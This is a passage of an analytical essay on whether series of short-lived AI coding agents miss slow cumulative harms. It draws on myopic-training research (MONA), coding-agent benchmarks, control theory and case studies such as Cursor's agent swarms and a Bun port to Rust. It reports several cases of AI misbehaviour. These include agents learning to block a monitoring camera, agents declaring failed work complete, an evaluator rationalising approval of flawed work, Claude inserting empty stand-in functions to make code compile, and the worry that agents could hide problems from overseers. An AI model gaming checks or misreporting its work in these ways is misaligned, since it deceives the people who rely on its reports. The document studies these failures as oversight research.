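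Each worker still finishes an hour sooner by taking the shortcut. In session 181, a worker that refused it would have the same 180-minute burden and would not save the 60 minutes. A worker could read the entire history, calculate the damage correctly and still maximize its reward by adding to the damage.

Only the reward horizon changes that choice. The first shortcut adds 1 minute to each later session, so refusing it is worthwhile only if the worker counts more than 60 later sessions. If the worker instead discounts each later session by a further factor of γ, and the project has no end date, the discounted total of added time is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) minutes. This exceeds 60 minutes only if γ is above 60/61, or about 0.984.

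Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent counts only a fixed number of later steps. If each session were one step, the agent would have to count 61 of them to refuse the first shortcut. In Camera Dropbox, however, longer horizons made agents more likely to block the camera. A horizon long enough to prevent the shortcut may therefore be long enough for the agent to learn a hack. Whether any horizon avoids both problems depends on the project.

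Refusing every shortcut would also be a mistake. In a project of 121 sessions, a worker near the end should take the shortcut because it will slow down few later sessions. Taking only the last 60 shortcuts saves 1,830 minutes in total, while taking all of them or none saves nothing.

The fourth premise, that small effects matter in total, holds here because nothing reduces the accumulated burden. Suppose instead that routine work removes 2 per cent of it between sessions, without taking extra time. The first shortcut then adds 1 minute to the next session, 0.98 to the one after, and so on, but never more than 50 minutes in total, however long the project lasts. That is less than the shortcut saves, so every worker should take it. If routine work removes only 1 per cent, the total can approach 100 minutes, and refusing the shortcut saves time only if the worker counts at least 92 later sessions.

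The premise is therefore a claim about rates, which must be measured for each project. The minutes in this example are invented, and measurements of how code deteriorates over many sessions are better evidence.

### Who has to look ahead

The fifth premise is that only a persistent agent would track slow effects. MONA suggests an alternative, since an overseer can consider an action's future harm when deciding whether to approve it. In the first session of a 200-session project, the overseer could count 199 minutes against the shortcut. A worker that cared only about the present session would then refuse to take it, without remembering anything or wanting anything from later sessions.

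The charge has to be roughly right. If the overseer thinks the shortcut will add 15 seconds to each later session instead of a minute, the charge falls to about 50 minutes and the worker takes the shortcut, as it would with any estimate below about 18 seconds. Filan identifies a similar weak point in MONA, where the approval fails when an overseer can foresee the benefit of an action but not what is wrong with it. An overseer could easily make that mistake with a shortcut that helps within the hour but slows work in other modules over months.

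Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, is more optimistic. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but does not know how. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion can still help if the person can recognize a good suggestion. Such an AI, he writes, may be best understood as a succession of separate agents, each of which optimizes over a very short time. His argument assumes that judging a plan is easier than producing one. For example, Lindner told Filan that he often sees that a student's research proposal is excellent although he would not have thought of it himself.

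Byrnes doubts that a supervisor can judge single steps well in the middle of a large project. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor cannot tell whether the question is useful without knowing a lot about the design so far. The auditor also has to pick the proposal that advances the project from perhaps a million similar ones, which is harder than approving a sensible one. In his view, an audit good enough to do this would come close to repeating the project.

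This supports a weaker version of the fifth premise. An overseer who knows what earlier sessions did, and weighs the problems it will cause for later ones, already has much in common with a persistent agent. But managing slow effects between modules may require less knowledge than the aeroplane does. Once modules have settled, they affect one another mainly through aggregate variables, so an overseer might need only a few totals, such as the minutes lost to old shortcuts. Totals are not enough when one detail matters as much as the applicant's nationality did.

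Workers may also act for the long term without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training does not guarantee myopic behaviour, because a model may have acquired a lasting character from other training. An AI model that had learned good engineering habits might avoid the shortcut for the same reason a conscientious contractor would. But if training then rewarded it for finishing each session quickly, it would lose 60 minutes of reward each time it followed those habits, and they might not last.

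A persistent agent can still track the wrong thing. Most of the western grid's engineers were watching the wrong oscillation in 1996, despite their experience. A persistent AI agent might also learn to hide problems from its overseers because it is rewarded over a long horizon.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to still worry about relying on short-horizon systems. Some long tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may fail to produce systems with only short-term goals, or may prefer to train directly for long-term results because that works better. Someone could also turn a capable short-horizon system into a dangerous long-horizon one fairly easily.

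The shortcut example shows that two functions have to span the sessions. One is keeping a record of how long the work used to take, and the other is making the harm to later workers count against today's worker. One persistent agent could do both, but so might a fixed reference combined with a standing penalty for shortcuts. The five premises also do not require the persistent agent to be an AI. A human project manager who stays from the first session to the last would satisfy them.

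## Evidence from software built over many short AI sessions

The third premise is that a worker's effects on other modules are too small to notice in one session. The fourth is that these effects add up over many sessions until they matter. Software is a good place to test both because its modules are visible as functions and files, researchers can count the sessions, and rerunning old tests shows whether earlier features still work.

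### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 36 programming problems that grow in stages. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add more programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections.

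Every checkpoint starts a new session. The agent receives the new specification and the code from the previous session, but no record of the earlier conversation. Under the standard prompt, it only has to satisfy the specification. The agents therefore work with a short horizon, both in how long they run and in what they are instructed to do.

The local measure was whether the new features passed hidden tests. Across the whole program, the researchers checked whether all earlier tests still passed and calculated two measures of code quality, erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

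Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options and never created a shared helper. The function grew by about 29 lines per session on average, the kind of gradual change the third and fourth premises describe.

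It is less clear that the change mattered. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Program length was a better predictor, correlating at −0.212 with the next pass rate and 0.502 with the next checkpoint's cost. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, but a longer program takes more work to read even when it is well organized.

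Prompts that asked for cleaner code also did not improve correctness. With GPT-5.5, one such prompt cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints that passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Erosion still usually rose from one checkpoint to the next, although with GPT-5.4 and the same prompt, the code improved over time.

Most failures had a simpler cause, which was that the agent got something wrong in the task it had just received. GPT-5.5 had the best results of the 15 models, but it passed all the tests of the new work at only 28.1 per cent of checkpoints. The specifications leave some unusual cases for the agent to infer, which may explain some of these errors.

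Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects written mainly by people. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. But among the human projects with enough history to compare, verbosity also rose in 68 per cent, not far below the agents' 75.5 per cent, and erosion rose in 53 per cent.

### The same task from two starting points

A more practical test of code quality is whether later changes succeed, which is how *SWE-CI* (2026) defines maintainability. But a later task may fail simply because it is harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the starting code from task difficulty by running each later task twice, once from code in which human developers had done the earlier tasks and once from code containing the agent's own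 earlier changes.

The study used 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and every task began in a fresh session. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the 5.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

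The table groups the pairs by the state of the agent's own code at the start of the session. The middle columns give the share of runs that ended with all old and new tests passing.

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
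| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes all earlier tests and has not already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

In two thirds of cases, the agent inherited a feature that was already faulty or missing. The previous session had produced no valid change in 28 per cent of cases, and in another 38 per cent its code ran but gave wrong results. Later agents almost never repaired these faults. They could not see the hidden tests, and nobody had asked them to look for old mistakes.

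When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, agents did about as well with it as with the developers' code. The confidence interval for passing every test ran from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. On the new task alone it ran from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a modest disadvantage remains possible. Pan and colleagues found no features of the earlier changes, such as size or complexity, that predicted trouble in the next task. Agents used fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, the more an earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed. Each standard increase in this overlap reduced token use by about 14 per cent.

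These results favour ordinary errors over the slow accumulation of individually harmless changes as the main explanation. A wrong result in one feature is large enough to detect in the session that causes it, if somebody runs the right test. It harms later sessions because it stays in the code.

But the experiment was too short to rule out slow accumulation. Its sequences had three tasks, and the developers' version of a typical task changed only 17 lines. The shortcut in the previous section's example did not start to add more work than it saved until after the 61st session. The gap on the new task widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, which could reflect slow accumulation or a growing number of plain faults.

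*SWE-Milestone* (2026) makes a similar comparison between starting each milestone from the project's official code and working continuously, where errors carry over from one milestone to the next. According to Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates on its 98 milestones fall from 80 to 38 per cent in the continuous setting. This drop shows that agents struggle with continuous work, but we can't tell from pass rates alone whether they made a few serious faults or many small ones.

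### Longer chains and larger steps

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on 69 longer chains of work. Each chain has 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours allowed per step. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then upgrades it through four later versions of the language. Nine models attempted every chain four times.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 per cent of the individual steps but completed only 18.5 per cent of its attempts at a whole chain without failing a step. If each step had an independent 56.8 per cent chance of success, an agent would complete a typical eight-step chain only about 1 per cent of the time, so the difference does not by itself show that damage accumulated.

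The actual figure is higher because successes and failures cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2 per cent of the steps that followed a success and 14.1 per cent of those that followed a failure. Inherited faults would cause this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty between chains or in ability between models. Zeng and colleagues propose a version of the test that starts each step from a correct solution, which would help distinguish these explanations, but they have not run it.

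Some of the failures had nothing to do with earlier work. Agents in eighteen of the chains have to make existing software faster. In 88.2 per cent of the failed steps in those chains, the program still gave correct output but was not fast enough to match the reference solution.

The agents' final reports bear more directly on the third premise, because they suggest that agents missed many problems and left many others unfixed after seeing them. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 per cent, it named a missing feature or failing check but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, classified the reports without knowing which model had written them.

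In one case, a DeepSeek model noticed that a program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Like the observers who took a new baseline at the start of each shift, it treated the state it inherited as normal, even though the documentation provided a fixed reference.

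Large changes are also difficult when there is no chain. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks built from the differences between successive releases of seven Python projects. The average task involves 21 files. GPT-5.2 solved 22.92 per cent of them, compared with 72.80 per cent of the mostly smaller repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks. This is evidence about how the size of a change affects difficulty, since the agent does not have to return repeatedly to its own work.

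### Agents that work in parallel

Agents can also interfere with one another within a single session. *CooperBench* (2026) has two agents each add one feature to the same code. The features are logically compatible, but the agents have to edit overlapping or dependent parts. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded 25 per cent of the time, a rate around 50 per cent lower than that of a single agent writing both features.

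*CooperBench* uses features chosen to interact, so its tasks do not form a nearly decomposable system and the first premise fails. The single agent had the advantage of seeing the whole assignment at once, and it did not need to remember anything between sessions.

Some conflicts are harder to spot than overlapping edits. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes one agent that renames a field in an interface while another writes code for the old version. The software that merges their changes reports no conflict, although the parts no longer fit together. But this effect between modules is fast, because it is fully present as soon as the changes are merged, and a test that uses both parts can reveal it.

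Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied a more favourable arrangement in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* A main agent stayed for the whole run and could assign parts of a program to subagents, each of which began with an empty conversation. The researchers compared how this team and a single agent rebuilt existing programs. Both could run the original program to see how it behaved.

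On 30 randomly chosen programs, the teams averaged 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points higher on hidden tests, depending on the generation of OpenAI's Sol models, and cost about three times as much. These gains are smaller than the typical 7-point difference between two runs of the same arrangement on one program. Still, dividing the work among short-lived subagents did not lower the average score.

The team also produced more modular code in longer runs. For one program that displays differences between files, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote 7,728 lines in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files and scored clearly higher at equal cost.

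Teams nevertheless broke working code more often and more severely. In 15 of the 22 breaks with an identified cause, an agent had changed code that every input passes through, and the change made the program reject valid inputs for other features. In 14 of those 15, the agent tested its change, but not with any input that the program now rejected. Single agents made the same kind of mistake in 15 of their 27 breaks with an identified cause.

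On a compiler for the Solidity programming language, an agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 tests, all of them one-line programs, and found no fault. The agent responsible was the main agent, which had been present since the beginning of the run. It had the continuity that the fifth premise asks for, but its tests did not cover the other features. (The team finished 20.4 points behind the single agent on this program, mostly because of tests that it had never passed.)

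Another failure came from a gap in the division of labour. To build a Lua interpreter, the main agent wrote the core and assigned each of nine libraries to a subagent. The single agent's program passed 76 tests that this one failed. Of these, 69 needed the core to give two of the libraries access to its record of active function calls, which no agent had provided. The comparison used only one run of each arrangement, so it shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

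### What merge and revert rates can detect

Companies use coding agents for months, so slow effects have more time to develop than they do in an experiment. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and concluded that the editor increased development speed in the short term and complexity in the long term. That order fits the fourth premise if the added complexity makes later work harder. It may not, because *SlopCodeBench* found only a weak link between erosion and later test results.

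Most companies have simpler records, such as counts of pull requests and reverts. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it merges into the main code. A revert undoes a merged change that causes trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked these figures at one company before and after a "2x mandate". The merge rate stayed almost flat. At the levels of AI use in April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen by a factor of 1.8 and reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, so reverts per pull request had fallen by about a fifth.

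The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The researchers caution that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the review process has changed. A constant merge rate could result from better code, or from worse code and more lenient reviewers.

The revert figures are somewhat more informative, because developers revert changes when problems appear after a merge. The figures are evidence against a surge of changes that quickly and obviously broke the product. But a developer can revert a change only after connecting it to a problem, and slow harm spread over a hundred changes may not be traceable to any single one. In the shortcut example, every change could pass review and never need to be reverted.

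Measuring slow effects would require following later work, for instance by recording how long similar changes take from one year to the next. The company's data include only one figure about time: after the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging. This reflects how difficult those changes were to review, but doesn't show whether they made later changes harder.

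When people review fewer changes, they also have fewer chances to notice a gradual decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that pull requests with traces of AI use typically had a lower rate of human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This pattern may not be general, though, because the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. That suggests the gap depended largely on who submitted the changes.

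### Fresh and resumed sessions

If the argument is right, a persistent agent will catch slow effects that a series of fresh workers would miss. Testing this requires giving both kinds of worker the same task. Orlanski and colleagues started every checkpoint with an empty conversation, and Pan and colleagues did the same for every task, so neither experiment shows what an agent with a longer memory would have done.

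Lyu and colleagues did make the comparison, with three difficult programs and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. One agent first worked on each program for 8 to 12 hours, until its progress had slowed. The researchers then continued from that point both by resuming the same session, with automatic summaries to keep the conversation within its limits, and by clearing the conversation every three hours and letting a fresh session continue from the existing code.

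The fresh sessions made more progress in the first hour in all six comparisons. By the end, scores were similar in five of them. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on the program that displays file differences, where the fresh sessions finished clearly ahead.

In that case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later, its program passed the same tests as before. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options, and got 10 to 20 more tests to pass within half an hour. Memory had apparently narrowed the resumed agent's attention to a problem it already knew about.

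This result goes against the fifth premise, but the test was limited. Each arrangement had only one to three runs, and the researchers chose the three programs instead of sampling them. Every session could also use the original program as a fixed reference, so a fresh worker could find an old fault by comparing the two programs, without knowing when the fault appeared or who caused it. Most software projects have no finished original to consult.

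The task also gave neither kind of worker a reason to take the shortcut. The specification stayed the same, and every agent had instructions to keep correcting differences until time ran out. A stronger test would change the requirements over dozens of sessions, judge each fresh worker only on its own session, and judge the persistent agent on the whole project.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reversed the experiment for data analysis by keeping the conversation and clearing the state of the code. Resets tended to help runs that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. The researchers suggest that a reset removes accumulated errors from weak runs and useful work from strong ones. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because the researchers measured the gain from a reset against a run that continued, and a continued run that did badly by chance would make the reset look helpful.

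*EvoArena* (2026) could better isolate the value of memory. After each step, it replaces the agent's code with the reference solution but lets agents with memory use what they learned earlier. Two agents with the same model, one with memory and one without, would face identical code at every step. The replacement also removes any damage the agent has done, so the design can test whether memory helps with the next task but not whether it helps an agent notice the slow effects of its own work.

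## Ways to track slow effects without a persistent agent

Tracking slow effects involves four jobs: remembering earlier states, comparing the present with a fixed reference, deciding whether the difference matters, and acting on it. The fifth premise treats these as a single task for a single agent. The shift observers who shared a reference of 25 degrees had already split the jobs, since no observer needed to remember the first day.

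| Means | Remember | Compare | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test suite | Stores the expected results | Yes | Pass or fail only | Can block a change |
| Budget | Stores a running total | With a set limit | By a fixed rule | Can block a change or charge for it |
| Periodic reviewer | Relies on the record | Yes | Yes | If authorized |
| Person in charge | For as long as they stay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

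### Reviewing the shortcut project

In the project with the tempting shortcut, each shortcut saves 60 minutes and adds 1 minute to every later session. Suppose the tasks also differ, so that session times vary at random by about 60 minutes. A reviewer who fits a straight line to n session times can estimate the slowdown per session with a typical error of

60 × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))) minutes.

With 20 sessions the error is 2.3 minutes, too large to detect a slowdown of 1 minute, but with 200 sessions it falls to 0.07 minutes. A reviewer who has never seen the project could therefore find, in one short session, a trend that no worker could see.

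But by then the project has lost 7,900 minutes. A benchmark would reveal the trend sooner. If someone makes the same small change to a copy of the project every 20 sessions, the time it takes might vary by only a few minutes, so a rise of 20 minutes would stand out.

Suppose a cleanup session takes 200 minutes and removes the whole burden. If every worker takes the shortcut and a cleanup follows every 20 sessions, each cycle saves 1,200 minutes, loses 190 to the burden and spends 200 on the cleanup. Over 200 sessions the project gains 8,100 minutes. The cleanup agent does not need a goal that extends to later sessions, because its reward can depend on how much the benchmark time falls before its own session ends. However, it might then learn to speed up only the benchmark.

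This works only because cleaning up takes little time. If removing twenty shortcuts took more than 1,010 minutes, refusing them would be better for the project.

Capping the burden works less well. A cap of 30 minutes stops the workers after 30 shortcuts, but over 200 sessions those 30 shortcuts still use up 3,735 more minutes than they save. MONA's overseer could instead penalize each worker for the harm in advance, but only for harm the overseer foresees.

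### Fast and slow controllers

Control engineers formalise this division of labour in composite control, which Joe Chow and Petar Kokotović developed in the 1970s. Engineers design one controller for a system's fast modes and another for its slow modes, then add the two outputs together.

The two-room building shows the steps, again with a heater in A1 that warms room A by 0.1 degrees an hour from a uniform 20 degrees. Let p be the difference between A1 and A2. The partition closes this difference at a rate of 2 per hour, and a fast controller that moves heat from the warmer cubicle to the cooler one can add another 2. Ignoring the small leak through the wall,

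dp/dt = 0.2 − 4p.

The difference settles at 0.05 degrees, half of what it would be without the controller. A similar controller works in room B. Neither changes its room's average temperature, because each only moves heat within its room.

Once the rooms have settled, the slow controller needs only their averages, a and b. It adds the same amount u, in degrees per hour, to both:

da/dt = 0.1 − 0.01(a − b) + u

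db/dt = 0.01(a − b) + u

Let s be the amount by which the building's average exceeds 20 degrees. Averaging the two equations cancels the flow through the wall and leaves

ds/dt = 0.05 + u.

A proportional controller responds to the present error, for example with u = −0.05s. The building then warms until s reaches 1 degree, where the cooling offsets the heater. The error cannot disappear, because the controller provides no cooling without one.

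An integral term removes this lasting error by using a running total of past errors, z:

dz/dt = s

u = −0.05s − 0.000625z

The system can settle only when z stops changing, which requires s = 0. At that point z is 80 degree-hours, and the integral term alone supplies the necessary cooling of 0.05 degrees an hour.

| Hours | Error with no slow controller | Error with proportional control | Error with integral term added |
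|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 7.50 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 15.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The slow controller stores only the number z, with no forecast and no explanation of why the building is warming. If badly tuned, it can add a slow oscillation of its own. Raising the setting from 0.000625 to 0.01, for example, would make the temperature overshoot 20 degrees and oscillate around it about every 65 hours before settling.

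An integral term also corrects only the variable it receives. In this example, the building's average returns to 20 degrees, but the heater still keeps the rooms 5 degrees apart, at 22.5 and 17.5. Removing that gap would require a second running total, and someone would have to know that the gap mattered.

### How the grid divides the work

The continental European grid controls its frequency in similar layers. In the fastest layer, called primary control, generators measure the frequency themselves and adjust their output in proportion to its deviation from the target. A deviation of 0.2 Hz activates the full 3,000-megawatt reserve within about 30 seconds.

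Suppose the grid had only two areas, A and B, each with half the reserve, and a 1,500-megawatt power station failed in A. If customers' demand stayed the same, each area would supply an extra 750 megawatts and the frequency would settle 0.1 Hz too low, because proportional control leaves a lasting error.

The next layer, secondary control, removes it over several minutes. Each area calculates its control error as

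E = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + K(f − 50).

Here f is the frequency, and K is the area's response to a change in frequency, in this case 7,500 megawatts per hertz. Area A is importing 750 megawatts more than planned, so its error is −750 − 750 = −1,500. Area B is exporting 750 more than planned, so its error is 750 − 750 = 0. Only A's controller acts. It adds up the error over time and raises A's generation until A has replaced all 1,500 megawatts and the error is zero. The frequency is then back at 50 Hz, and B's generators return to their schedule.

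Two aggregate variables, the exchange and the frequency, are enough to identify which module has the fault, so A's controller needs no information about individual generators in B.

Operators then bring in slower reserves by hand, so the automatic ones are free for the next failure. The slowest layer corrects grid time, which is a running total of frequency errors. This layer has a memory, a fixed reference and a rule, but no part of it makes open-ended plans.

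The grid can run its slow layer by rule because a lasting institution maintains the rule. Engineers chose the variables, set the limits, and added alarms after earlier ones had proved inadequate. People still had to decide who would supply the missing energy after the clock deviation of 2018. The layers also depend on correct measurements, which TenneT's controller did not have in January 2019.

### A million moves by separate workers

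Short-lived AI workers have completed a very long task with hardly any memory. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

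MAKER assigns every move to new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which are passed to the calls for the following move.

Even one mistake in a thousand moves would make a flawless run practically impossible. MAKER therefore collects several answers for each move and accepts one when it leads every other by k votes. If a correct answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, the vote succeeds with probability

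1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is about 35 per cent. A lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

Voting fails if the workers keep making the same mistake. MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. Most moves needed few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

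The strategy and the position carried all the long-term information. With the previous move added, a worker had everything it needed to know about the past, so no hidden effects could build up. MAKER is therefore good evidence that memory can lie outside the workers, but it provides little evidence about slow effects between modules. Meyerson and colleagues also built the strategy and the division into single moves into the design from the start. They claim success only in carrying out a known plan, and they leave open which important problems can be divided this way.

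They also see a safety benefit, because a worker with a narrow view and a tiny task is easier to audit and has fewer chances to collude with others.

### Planners, workers and judges

Software agents have to discover the plan as well as follow it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments at Cursor in which hundreds of agents worked on one project. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three because most were waiting for locks on the file. Removing the locks helped, but the agents avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

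That failure supports the worry behind the fifth premise. Cursor responded by separating the roles. Planners explore the code and write tasks, workers complete the tasks without coordinating with each other, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle starts fresh. This system wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in close to a week.

The code, the tasks and the stated goal carried information from one cycle to the next. Lin reports that the agents still need periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision, so running for long periods without a restart was part of the problem at Cursor. He gives no measured comparison with a persistent agent, and the amount of code the agents produced does not show how good it was.

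The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports a later test with a clearer outcome, in which Cursor asked an old and a new version of the system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original program or to the test suite used to score their work. After four hours the new version scored between 73 and 85 per cent, depending on the models, and the old one between 11 and 77. Every configuration of the new version eventually reached 100 per cent.

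With the Grok 4.5 model, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000. On the most contested file, 1,173 agents ran into 7,771 conflicts. That is fewer than seven per agent, a minor problem for each but a severe one in total. Cursor points out that every change passes through its version control system, where collisions first become visible. Counting them there gives an aggregate variable that no single worker has.

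Planners in the old version also unknowingly built the same thing in different ways, a problem Cursor calls "split-brain design". In the new version, agents recorded decisions in shared design documents, and the compiler checked the code's references to them. Agents also maintained a short field guide that every new agent received. When workers flagged a bloated file, an outside agent split it up. With one pair of models, the finished program shrank from 64,305 lines to 9,908.

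Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. The design also may not avoid a persistent agent. A summary by the blog akillness describes a Cursor design in which a root planner holds the goal for the entire project and receives the workers' notes and concerns. If one such planner ran from beginning to end, it would be close to the agent that the fifth premise requires.

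In a post on harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and files, Anthropic describes a smaller system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expands a short request into a specification. Before each piece of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on how to test it. Afterward, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. One agreement, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

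A single agent given the same request built a game maker whose characters did not respond to the controls, because the connection between two parts of the program was broken. The three-agent system's game worked but cost more than 20 times as much. Each system was run only once, but the single agent's bug was the kind that a worker looking at one module would miss.

The specification and the agreements served as fixed references, but the evaluator did not apply them reliably at first. In early runs it found real problems, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. An engineer read the evaluator's logs and revised its instructions over several rounds until its judgement was acceptable.

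Anthropic has since moved towards longer-lived agents. According to AI Engineer, a conference site, its earlier design first turned the request into lasting files, including a list of features. That design restarted the agent regularly, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached the limit of its memory. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and ran one continuous session with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6 it also stopped dividing the work into stages, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours.

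These runs lasted hours, so they are weak evidence about projects that take months. But they show that developers may abandon short sessions once their models no longer need them. A team that wants short-horizon workers for safety would have to keep the extra structure even when it slows the work down.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest of these cases also had the most visible human involvement. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's account. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at standard prices.

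Several written records connected the sessions. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns. Other instances then compiled a table showing how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. When the first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the system saved them to files and divided them among the instances. Two reviewers checked each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

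The main fixed reference was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests. In the two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all platforms, and he checked by hand that the tests were running.

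For most of the 11 days, Sumner also read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong, so he served as the port's persistent agent. At one stage he asked for code that compiled, and Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which met the immediate request but left the program incomplete. Sumner noticed the pattern and told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification. Claude stopped using the stand-ins within hours.

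Willison (2026), a software developer, found independent evidence that Anthropic's coding tool already includes the Rust version. The port did introduce 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and one of them was a slow effect that neither a record nor a test suite stopped. Bun stores long file names in a list that grows as it encounters more of them. During the port, an instance set the size of the list's blocks to a provisional 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that the proper value should be set in a later phase. Nobody had the job of acting on the comment, and no later phase changed the value. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and Bun crashed on real projects that exceeded it.

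The old version had an even slower problem, a leak of about 3 megabytes of memory each time a running program used Bun to build a project. After 2,000 builds, memory use was 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 in the new version. Bun's developers already had many tests for such leaks, but the tests missed this one. They fixed it after extending a tool to track all the memory that Bun's own code requests. A port checked only against the old tests could have kept the leak, because those tests missed what their writers had overlooked.

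### Choosing what to record

Records have the same weakness. In describing how AI agents use memory, Anthropic notes that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. In the building with integral control, a log of the average temperature would show a steady 20 degrees even though the rooms were 5 degrees apart.

Version control stores the complete code at each commit, so a reviewer who thinks of a new measurement today can apply it to last year's code. A building's room temperatures, by contrast, have to be measured at the time. But the stored code does not show how long a change took, which alternatives the agent rejected, or what users complained about, unless someone recorded those too.

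A fixed reference can also become outdated. If the building's owner decides that 22 degrees would be more comfortable and turns up the heating, a slow controller with a reference of 20 will gradually counteract the extra heat, and its integral term will keep adding cooling until the owner's change has no effect. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly points out that a harness's assumptions about what a model cannot do can become outdated as models improve.

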